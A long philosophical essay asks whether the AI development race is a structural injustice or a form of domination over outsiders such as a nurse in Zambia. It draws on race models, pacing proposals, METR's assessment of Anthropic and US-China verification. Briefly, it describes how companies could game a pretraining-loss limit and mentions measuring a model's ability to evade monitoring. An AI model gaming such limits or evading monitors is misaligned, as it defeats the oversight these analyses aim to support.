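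The most promising reason is that other people gain from what endangers the nurse. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that part of what is wrong in Sandy's case is that nobody should be so insecure about housing, particularly in a rich society where others benefit from the practices that caused the insecurity. Investors in a developer may similarly grow rich from an early release that makes the nurse less safe. She may benefit from the model too, but probably much less than they do.

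Calling the race a structural injustice does not rule out domination. In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young says that structural injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups with "domination or deprivation", while giving others power or wide opportunities. By deprivation she means lacking what one needs to develop and use one's abilities. In *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, David Estlund (2020) points out that because of the "or", a case can meet this definition without involving domination. Someone who thinks the race is unjust but does not dominate has to rely on the threat of deprivation, which in the nurse's case could mean losing her wages, health or life.

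### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

Maeve McKeown thinks that Young paid too little attention to how much more some participants can do than others. In her chapter of the book she edited with Browne, McKeown divides structural injustice into three kinds. It is pure when nobody intends or can foresee it, and nobody can correct it without changing society wholesale. It is avoidable when people can foresee it and some agents could correct it but fail to. It is deliberate when powerful agents could correct it but keep it going because they benefit.

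She classes the housing shortage as avoidable, relying on Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, but only 10% of tenants do. A programme that gave poor families in the South Bronx legal help from 2005 to 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. If one local scheme can do that, governments could do much more. Sweatshops are her example of deliberate injustice, because she thinks multinational clothing companies use lobbying and weak codes of conduct to keep labour cheap. She doubts that there are any pure cases, though climate change may be one, since ending it might require a different economic system.

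McKeown's definitions leave a gap, as climate change shows. Scientists have foreseen it for decades, so it isn't a pure injustice if "pure" means that nobody could foresee it. But if no existing agent can end it, it isn't an avoidable injustice either. In practice, McKeown seems to give more weight to whether anyone can remedy an injustice than to whether anyone foresaw it.

McKeown doesn't offer these three categories as an alternative to domination. She says structures are unjust when they result in the oppression or domination of social groups, and she thinks landlords dominate tenants because they can evict them with the state's backing. In *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) objects that she never makes clear what an injustice is and wrongly treats power and domination as the same thing. If he is right about power, we can use her categories to ask who could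 change an arrangement without assuming that anyone who could dominates others.

### The competition over benchmarks

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply McKeown's division to competition over benchmarks in AI development. A benchmark is a standard test, made up of a dataset and a scoring method, used to rank models. The lab with the top-ranked model gains prestige, citations and trust. Branford and Kraft argue that competition for these rewards harms smaller labs that cannot afford to take part, researchers whose work the popular benchmarks don't measure, and users who are badly served by benchmarks built around English and Western facts.

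Branford and Kraft class this competition as an avoidable structural injustice. It resembles a pure structural injustice because no single actor created it and researchers keep it going through ordinary work, mostly with good intentions. But its harms are now foreseeable, and Branford and Kraft think its most influential participants have a real capacity to change it. Well-funded labs increasingly create the most popular benchmarks, and technology companies profit from the results. They do not call the injustice deliberate, because nobody set the system up to cause harm.

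That last step is too quick, because McKeown counts an injustice as deliberate when agents keep it going for their own benefit, whether or not they started it. Branford and Kraft themselves report that OpenAI paid for a difficult mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and that its role stayed secret until it released a model that it advertised partly on the model's FrontierMath results. This shows that OpenAI tried to profit from the system, but not that it tried to keep smaller labs at a disadvantage, which would be better evidence of a deliberate injustice.

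Branford and Kraft's claim about capacity also needs more support. A famous lab can influence which tests people care about, but if it alone stopped publishing scores, its rivals might get the attention instead. Branford and Kraft accept that change will take collective action, which leaves open how readily the labs could act together.

They don't assess whether benchmarking dominates people. They think someone could argue that it does in Young's sense, by excluding people from decisions, but that argument would require examining the AI industry's political influence, which they say they lack the space to do. Their paper therefore shows how to describe a competition as unjust without first deciding whether it dominates people, but it gives no reason to think the competition doesn't dominate them.

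### Which kind of injustice is the race?

The same steps give a provisional answer for the race as a whole. Nobody intends a catastrophe, but people can foresee the risk of one, since experts on the Delphi panel gave a numerical estimate of it. The remaining question is whether anyone could put things right. The rivalry between American companies looks avoidable, since one government could bind them all, while the rivalry between states is closer to pure structural injustice.

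The whole race would move towards the pure kind if restraint by one country handed the lead to another that was equally careless, and if neither could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. Nothing any one government did would then make the nurse safer. The race would be clearly avoidable if there were rules that made models safer without anyone falling far behind, or if rival governments would match each other's restraint. How we classify the race therefore depends heavily on the evidence about whether firms and states could stop.

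To call it deliberate, we would need evidence about motives. A clothing company profits from its workers' poverty, while a developer gains from not having to pay for the nurse's safety but gains nothing from her being in danger. Strong evidence would be that a company or government knew a rule would protect outsiders and blocked it to keep its own advantage. Lobbying against a rule is weaker evidence, because the lobbyist may sincerely think the rule is useless. The American executive order against state AI laws would likewise count as deliberate only if officials believed those laws protected people and wanted to get rid of them anyway.

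This classification is a problem for the view that the race is unjust but doesn't dominate. If the race is avoidable, identifiable agents could reduce the danger to the nurse but choose not to. Lukes would call them powerful, and an agent-centred republican would want to know who checks them. If the race is pure and nobody could do much about it, it is easier to deny that anyone dominates her, but less clear why her situation is unjust and not merely unfortunate.

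### Injustice without a wrongdoer

This debate predates Young's work. In 1971, Catholic bishops meeting in Rome wanted to count the injustice of social institutions as a kind of sin. Pope John Paul II later accepted that sinful structures exist, but insisted that the real responsibility always lies with individuals.

Estlund asks when people are entitled to resentment or indignation. Someone who stubs a toe may be angry at the stone, but the stone hasn't wronged them. Victims of structural injustice usually believe that they have a real grievance, and it matters to them whether they are right. Estlund argues that a social pattern cannot justify a grievance by itself, though he doesn't assume that every grievance needs a culprit.

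Suppose a hurricane, rather than the housing market, had left Sandy with nowhere affordable to live. If nobody could have prevented the damage, she would have no one and nothing to resent. Young would agree, since she contrasts Sandy with someone whose house a hurricane has blown away. But almost any pattern of advantage and disadvantage could in principle have natural causes, so the pattern can't be what makes Sandy's situation a wrong. The wrong must have something to do with how people brought the situation about, and if none of them acted wrongly, it is hard to say what.

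Going back to the word "domination" would not solve this problem. Estlund imagines a town called Plainville where the police deter mugging until a hurricane destroys the force and makes it impossible to replace for several years. The stronger residents can now mug the weaker ones with impunity, so by Pettit's definition the hurricane has caused the stronger to dominate the weaker. One could reply that the weaker residents have a grievance once the others neglect to restore protection. Estlund agrees that such neglect may be wrong, but it can't explain what was unjust before the neglect began.

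Estlund thinks Young gave up on blame too early. People can be at fault for carelessness and for what they fail to do, and an old wrong can go on having victims. If a builder ignored the safety code decades ago and the building collapses today, he has wronged the people inside even if he is dead. In Sandy's case, Estlund would look for fault among past lawmakers and lobbyists. In the AI race, the candidates for blame include living people, such as managers who skip a safety test and officials who don't ask whether anyone ran it. Their faults may account for much of the nurse's danger, though perhaps not all of it, since many small faults can add up to a danger out of proportion to any of them.

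Stephanie Collins, in *Rage Against the Machine*, argues that we can resent a structure even where there are too few culprits. She thinks Estlund is wrong to treat a structure as a pattern of results that could have any cause. For Collins, a structure is a lasting thing made of people in roles, as a machine is made of parts. A hurricane can leave someone just as poor as a structure can, but it is not made of people and their choices.

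Collins then distinguishes the target of anger from its audience. Patriarchy cannot hear a woman who is angry at it, but the people whose conduct sustains it can. Her anger may lead them to notice what they are doing and change it, which is part of the purpose of blame. They can also respond on the structure's behalf, as a head of government may apologise for a crime the state committed centuries ago without admitting personal guilt.

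This gives the nurse's anger at the race a point, but the comparison with an apology doesn't carry over well, because a state is a group agent with someone authorised to speak for it, while nobody could apologise for the race as a whole. Collins is also describing people who can hardly avoid taking part in an unjust structure. That fits someone who grew up in a sexist society better than an executive who decides when to release a model. The nurse could reasonably resent the executive as well as the race.

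Estlund raised his doubt again in a 2025 talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, although he grants that some hierarchies seem wrong even when nobody is to blame. If he is right, any part of the nurse's danger that is nobody's fault is bad for her but doesn't wrong her, though that would still be a good reason to reduce it.

### If the race goes well

Dropping the word "domination" has some advantages. The nurse no longer has to show that anyone holds power over her, or that her position resembles a slave's. The objection can also include her baby, who can hardly be called dominated but can be endangered or unfairly disadvantaged just as she can.

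The drawback of this view is clear if we imagine that the race turns out well. By 2040 there has been no catastrophe, AI has helped to produce a cheap cure for malaria, and the nurse's clinic is far better than it was. If she complained that the race would harm her, she was mistaken. A complaint that others would gain at her expense mostly no longer applies, since she has gained too.

Someone whom the race never harmed may still have a complaint about risk, depending on why nothing went wrong. If the world was lucky, she can object to what the developers did, just as a person can object if a friend played Russian roulette on them while they slept. If the models were never very dangerous, or the developers were careful throughout, she has little to complain about on grounds of risk. A republican would say that she was still at the developers' mercy the whole time, as a kind master's slaves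 are at his mercy.

Someone who avoids the word "domination" could still call it unjust that she had no say, however well things went. But Young called exclusion from decisions domination in 1990, and it is close to Gädeke's systemic domination, so this would only change the label. A more consistent opponent would accept that the complaint lapses if things go well. Zambians have no say over most research in other countries, and if the research is safe, it is far from obvious that this wrongs them.

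The choice of word also affects what would satisfy the nurse today. If her complaint is about harm, developers could meet it with safer models and a fund to compensate victims, even if they alone decided how safe was safe enough. If it is about domination, she also needs some way to hold them to those promises. The two complaints also need different evidence. A complaint about danger is only as strong as the estimate behind it, so anyone who thinks the Delphi panel's 16.6% is far too high will give the complaint less weight. To show that she is dominated, she would have to establish that someone could endanger her and that nobody could stop them on her behalf, however unlikely they are to do it.

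## Could the leading firms and states stop the race?

Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the nurse in Zambia faces a total risk of 9.6%. Her risk falls to zero if all five stop, but only to 7.8% if one does. The remaining four may then hurry to win that developer's customers, and if this raises the risk from each of them to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%.

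In this example, she would be no safer if any one developer stopped alone, but the five together decide whether she faces any risk at all. On Lovett and Pettit's test, they could jointly dominate her only if they were a capable team, whose members would know that they all wanted to stop and that they had a way to do it. The dispute about domination therefore depends partly on which actors could actually stop the others.

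The result depends on how much the others hurry. If the risk from each of the remaining four rose to only 2.2%, the total risk would be 8.5%, and the first developer would have lowered it somewhat by leaving. At 3% each, the total would be 11.5%, higher than if the developer had stayed. The risks may also not be independent. If all five relied on the same flawed method and would fail in the same circumstances, the total would be 2% from the start, and one developer's exit would change nothing.

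### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of how rivalry erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

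Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. If the leader keeps a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for an average payoff of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up an average payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader kept 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, and its average payoff of almost 0.5 would beat the 0.4 it would get by losing. The highest safety level the leader can keep without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore 0.6. In general, this limit is the leader's lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

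If e, which measures how much the teams care about who wins, rises to 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster goes from 40% to 70%. The risk increases even though neither team has become less competent and neither wants a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This complicates efforts to slow the race by agreement, because developers can hardly agree on limits without knowing something about one another's progress.

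The model is now mainly of historical interest. It has one winner, each team chooses its safety level only once, and the teams cannot negotiate. Real developers release one AI system after another, watch what their rivals do and sometimes talk to them.

Newer work also drops the assumption that capability is fixed. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI increasingly speeds up the research that produces its successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that this acceleration is about five months ahead of the scenario. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. So even forecasters who expect very fast progress treat a slowdown as something people could choose.

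Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, modelled how several ways of slowing progress would affect it. If developers agree not to train models above a certain level, their researchers may keep finding better methods that nobody is allowed to use yet. A developer that later breaks the agreement can apply this reserve of methods all at once, and may end up close to where it would have been without the agreement. Diverting chips from research or delaying releases builds up a similar reserve. Larsen and colleagues still think such a slowdown would be worthwhile because it gains time. But because of the reserve, the reward for breaking an agreement could grow the longer the agreement lasts, a problem the 2013 model could not represent.

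### "Others will build it anyway"

Developers often say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that each company can slow only its own work, so a company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". In the example of the five developers, one developer's pause achieves nothing only if the other four add as much risk as it removes. That is a strong assumption, because rivals that are already working as fast as they can have little room to speed up.

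Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which holds that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The absence of a company with these effects would make a difference. If a leader accelerates the others, they might slow down when it stops, because they would have to work out for themselves what they now learn from it.

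The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is better evidence that no single firm controls the outcome. Amazon and Mistral have released such models, and so has Moonshot, with Kimi K3. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running and adapting it, whatever its developer later decides.

If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stopped, most of the world's AI hardware would also remain in other hands. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, of which the three companies together had fewer than 4 million. Much of the rest belonged to Google and Meta, and chips are no use for frontier research without people who know how to train a frontier model.

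Some developers have written the argument into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause that year, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. In the example, each of the five developers could apply that reasoning to its own 2% risk, and the nurse would still face a combined risk of 9.6%.

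Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it expects these numbers would shift if developers coordinated on the pace of development. So at least some of what the company does now depends on what it expects from its rivals.

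A commitment that depends on what rivals do can make things worse or better. If every developer will relax its safeguards once one of them has, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. But if each would hold back as long as the others did, they are like the two strangers in Ingham and Lovett's game, and they race only because they doubt one another.

### What one company can do about its own pace

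METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated how fast Anthropic, a leading developer, is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

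If that is right, much of the speed comes from how far a company lets AI do the research, which each company can control by itself. Amodei proposes limiting this by law. A single company could also impose the limit on itself, but it would lose more progress than before, because at twice the old rate a three-month pause gives up as much as a six-month pause used to.

METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could "accelerate other AI developers". That concern fits the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information can make a race more dangerous. The redactions also make it harder for rivals to learn how fast Anthropic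 is going, which they would want to know before agreeing to slow down with it.

### The leading firms together

By autumn 2026, the leading developers would probably have known if they all wanted to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after Dario Amodei's first essay in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right even if the details needed work. Researchers also move between the companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, had previously worked at OpenAI.

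The wish may not be sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the corporate documents that Saeri and colleagues collected in early 2026, before the September statements, only 15% of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, while 85% acknowledged discrimination. But a group can be a capable team without already having the wish, as long as its members would find out if they all had it. Company heads who discuss the idea in public within days of one another seem to meet this condition.

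It is less clear that the leading firms and states know of a way to act. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in its first stage of training, so a lower number is better. After this stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it skills such as writing code.

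OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, a limit slightly below today's loss would soon constrain OpenAI.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5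 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily avoid the limit by making its model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinitely bad loss, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data to find them.

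The third objection is that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. He would keep loss as one measure and add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Another possibility is to limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define this use so that companies could not get round the limit by relabelling their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research outside the limit.

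Even with a good measure, someone has to judge whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it, when the company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Days later Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. If a company and friendly evaluators can disagree about a threshold that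 the company wrote for itself, rivals would probably disagree more about a shared one.

The law is another obstacle. Amodei says some coordination that would make a real difference is "legally challenging" and needs the government's support. Pachocki's idea is that each developer should adopt the limits for itself. This might be easier to defend than a contract between competitors, but a court could still ask whether the effect was the same.

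The companies can sign a common document when the government wants them to. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies did not agree to slow down. In Basu's summary of the terms, they will press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

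On this evidence, the leading American developers are close to being a capable team for slowing their own work. They could find out within a week whether they all want to slow down. They still need an agreed measure of progress, someone to judge whether each company is keeping to it, and legal permission. They have public proposals for at least the first two. The neighbours around the park had no comparable way to begin. A strict agent-centred republican can say that a plan under negotiation is not yet a plan, so the developers do not jointly dominate the nurse. But this view has the strange implication that a safety agreement might make them start to dominate her on the day they settle on a good measure of progress.

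The leading firms and states could not stop the race even if they tried. China is only months behind the United States, and neither Moonshot nor Mistral signed anything at the White House.

### What the US government could do alone

The US government is a group agent with procedures for reaching a decision, although Congress, the president and the courts may disagree. It can bind the companies on its territory by law, without first having to find out whether five rivals want the same thing.

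Suppose that three of the five developers in the example are American and the government stops all three. If the other two carry on as before, the nurse's risk falls from 9.6% to 4.0%. To bring it back to 9.6%, each would have to raise the risk it creates from 2% to about 4.9%, whereas a rise to 2.5% was enough to cancel out one developer's exit. As long as neither went above 3.2%, the government would have cut the nurse's risk by more than a third, and so would count as powerful on Lukes's test.

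Washington also has some power over developers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If losing access to these chips doubled the time Moonshot needed between major releases, Washington would have halved a leading Chinese developer's rate of releases. But Moonshot would still be releasing models, and it could turn to Chinese chips, as Meituan did.

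Slowing a rival does not by itself make the nurse safer. Moonshot might use the extra months for testing, or it might test less because it has fewer chips to spare. The effect on American companies is just as uncertain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead lets the leader keep more safety, so the chip rule could help the nurse if American developers used their lead to be careful. But greater enmity reduces how much safety a given lead allows, and the Chinese government is unlikely to see the rule as friendly. The rule also does nothing about the part of the acceleration that comes from AI doing research, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in computing power.

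Open-weight models limit what the government can achieve even at home. It could forbid Amazon to release another such model, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Some risk would therefore remain even if everyone stopped, for as long as people could run and modify existing models, whereas in the example it falls to zero.

Even with these limits, the government has a great deal of control over the leading companies' pace, and it is mostly using that control to keep them ahead. An agent-centred republican would not conclude from this alone that the government dominates the nurse. Being able to stop others from endangering her is different from being able to interfere with her, and a bystander who fails to help is not usually a master. But the government is more than a bystander, because it promotes the race and has tried to prevent state legislatures from restraining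 developers.

### The United States and China together

A joint halt by the US and Chinese governments would stop most of the leading developers. Mistral could continue, as could anyone able to build on an open-weight model, but they would have far fewer chips and no developers working at the frontier to learn from.

The two governments do not now share a wish to stop, so the relevant test is whether each would recognise that wish in the other if they did. Amodei's second essay mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give officials a way to talk, but reporting an accident is very different from offering to halt. Each government would also have reason to suspect that such an offer was a trick to gain time. Each would therefore need a way to verify the other's conduct before it could be confident that the other wanted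 to stop.

Enemies have cooperated to restrain an arms race before. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than improvements in AI. Inspectors can check data centres, chips and electricity use, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files, and people can copy a model's weights onto ordinary disks.

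In one respect, a complete halt would be easier to verify than a speed limit. Nobody would need to agree on what a given loss means, because any large training run would break the agreement. But companies train new models on the same kinds of chips they use to run existing ones for customers. Unless the two countries also turned those services off, inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing, and would face the problem of definition that Westover and Sheffield are trying to solve.

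METR's time at Anthropic gives some idea of how difficult inspection would be. Anthropic had invited the evaluators in, yet after eleven weeks they were still very uncertain. They had also planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which is close to what a treaty inspector would want to know. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway. More encouragingly, the redactions hid evidence from the public but not from METR, and an inspector bound to secrecy could likewise see what a rival may not. The two governments would then have to find inspectors they both trusted, and it is not obvious who they would be.

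Any agreement would also have to deal with research that continued during the halt. If each side's scientists kept improving their methods on paper, each side would know that the other could restart from a more advanced point. Larsen and colleagues warn that such unused progress can also leak or be stolen. A halt that covered research too would remove this danger, but compliance would be nearly impossible to check.

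The United States and China do not currently form a team capable of stopping the race. Like Ingham and Lovett's strangers, each holds back from cooperating because it doubts the other. They could change this by building up inspection over some years, as the superpowers did with missiles, but they may not have that long if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei himself thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely.

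### Stopping and steering

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices made by AI developers and the societies that govern AI. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are, while continuing to train new ones.

Suppose one of the five developers in the example finds a way to cut its own risk from 2% to 1% without losing ground. The total risk falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. This reduction is smaller than the one it would achieve by stopping if nobody reacted, but it gives rivals no new reason to hurry, so it is more likely to last. If all five adopt the method, the total falls to 4.9%.

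Amodei claims that good practices do spread in this way. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He is not a neutral source, but something like this happened publicly with outside evaluators. In September Anthropic committed to giving them employee-like access, Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord that called for outside evaluation. But a company sacrifices much less by promising to admit evaluators than by delaying for six months, and competition for staff probably does more to spread practices that require small sacrifices than large ones.

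Governments can also steer AI development without stopping it. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions but not to reduce them. The companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish who can stop a release and whether that person has ever done so. One company could do this soon without asking its rivals to slow down.

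Many more agents can influence the race than can stop it. A developer that cannot end the race still decides whether to run another month of tests, and it cannot blame its rivals for every risk it takes, since some precautions are almost no burden. To that extent, particular companies already control part of the danger to the nurse, which is what the view that each developer dominates her requires. But if all five developers took every precaution that rivalry allows and so halved their risks, she would still face a 4.9% risk. Only a joint stop would remove the rest, and nobody can currently order one.

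## Does competition protect outsiders from domination or deepen it?

Since nobody can order a joint stop, the power to endanger the nurse in Zambia is spread over several companies and at least two governments. Republicans usually welcome this kind of dispersal. They want political power divided among parliaments, courts and provinces, and some think a competitive market does the same for economic power. If they are right, and if the argument carries over to AI, the race may protect outsiders from domination even while it endangers them.

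### Why competition frees a customer

Adam Smith thought that markets had freed people from feudal dependence. A tradesman earns his living from a hundred or a thousand customers, so he is a little obliged to all of them but not dependent on any one. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor 2013) contrasts this with Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was for a long time nearly the only employer. A worker there who disliked how a manager treated him had almost nowhere else to work.

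Ingham and Lovett make the same point about buyers. A firm that runs a whole company town dominates a resident because it could refuse to sell her something it disapproves of, or charge more than she can afford. In a perfectly competitive market, where each firm is too small to affect the price, a firm that tried this would only lose a sale.

Together, the firms could still stop the buyer by each cutting output until the price rose above what she could afford. But even if every firm wanted this, none would cut its output alone, since that would barely change the price, and none would expect the others to follow. Like the deadlocked strangers in Ingham and Lovett's game, the firms lack the ability to frustrate her choice, so they don't dominate her.

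Markets seldom stay competitive unless the law bans price-fixing. Ingham and Lovett point out that such laws stop firms from coordinating to restrict output, but don't make it impossible for every firm to restrict it. Consumers' freedom therefore depends partly on their suppliers' inability to cooperate.

Taylor thinks republicans should celebrate competitive markets for the same reason they celebrate the rule of law. In an early essay, Pettit wrote that a dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will". A firm in a perfectly competitive market cannot interfere with its customers in either way, because supply and demand set its price and customers it treats badly will leave. Taylor thinks such a market eliminates economic power rather than just dispersing it.

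Pettit's own defence of markets in *Freedom in the Market* is more reserved, as he is "complacent" (his word) about market exchange rather than enthusiastic. He agrees that in a well-functioning labour market a worker could leave an abusive employer for another. He had also argued in *Republicanism* that a seller who undercuts a rival doesn't dominate it, because the rival can cut its price in turn. On his account, the overall results of people's dealings in a market may limit what someone can do, much as the natural environment does, but they don't dominate her, because they don't impose anyone's will on her.

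### Critics of Pettit's complacency

Sagar (2019) argues in *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* that Pettit shouldn't be so complacent about markets. If the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, then Gaus's general with private missiles is not an unusual case, because markets are full of people who could upset our lives without asking us. Most people in the world would then be in the position of slaves. Sagar concludes that we should doubt the republican idea of freedom rather than abolish markets.

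Sagar also thinks Pettit is wrong to treat a market as a series of exchanges between two parties. When competition from a Taiwanese company disrupts someone's life, courts, trade bodies and governments have all made decisions that allowed the company to compete. Sagar asks whether a flood counts as interference if the state failed to collect the taxes needed to repair the flood defences. He doesn't think everyone who disagrees about this is simply mistaken about the facts.

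Sagar's comparison with Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist, is a warning for anyone who says that the AI race cannot dominate people because nobody intends its results. Hayek had an idea of freedom much like Pettit's, and he argued that markets don't restrict freedom at all because nobody intends their outcomes. Most republicans don't want to accept that conclusion.

In *Market Freedom*, MacGilvray (2022) defines market freedom as being able to make others bear a burden without having to answer to them for it. If you outbid another family for a house, for example, you owe them no explanation. This definition describes the nurse's position better than anything in Pettit's defence. In a review of *Liberal Freedom*, Lovett asks why we allow this freedom, given that buying and selling inevitably do collateral harm. MacGilvray rejects Pettit's distinction between intended and unintended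 constraints. He thinks we should ask whether a constraint makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do, and whether human beings could remove it.

In an ordinary market, people make one another worse off, and the family that lost the house may outbid someone else next month. The nurse does hardly anything that makes Google or Moonshot worse off, so she gains very little from the freedom that lets them endanger her. An agent-centred republican could accept this and ask who decided to leave her exposed. The answer is probably the governments that let developers release models without her consent, and the complaint would then be about those governments' power over foreigners.

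### Choosing among sellers and living with risks

Suppose a customer can buy from any of five sellers, each of which has a 2% chance of refusing to serve her. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the nurse's total risk is 9.6%. Her risk is higher because she needs every developer to avoid a catastrophe, while the customer needs only one seller to serve her. Adding a sixth developer would therefore put the nurse in more danger unless it made the others safer, even though a sixth seller would make the customer more secure.

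Competition also disciplines a firm only through customers who can take their business elsewhere. The nurse's disapproval does not reduce a developer's sales. If customers care more about a model's abilities than about strangers' safety, the careful developer will lose business.

Competition leaves each leading AI developer some discretion over its pace, because each is big enough to affect how fast the others go. A competitive market takes away a firm's discretion over price only when there are many firms and each is small. The leading developers are more like the American hospitals that Taylor describes. Even a large city may have only a few, and they often collude over nurses' pay. If rivalry did take away a developer's discretion over pace, the developer would not be endangering outsiders at will, but it could still endanger them with impunity.

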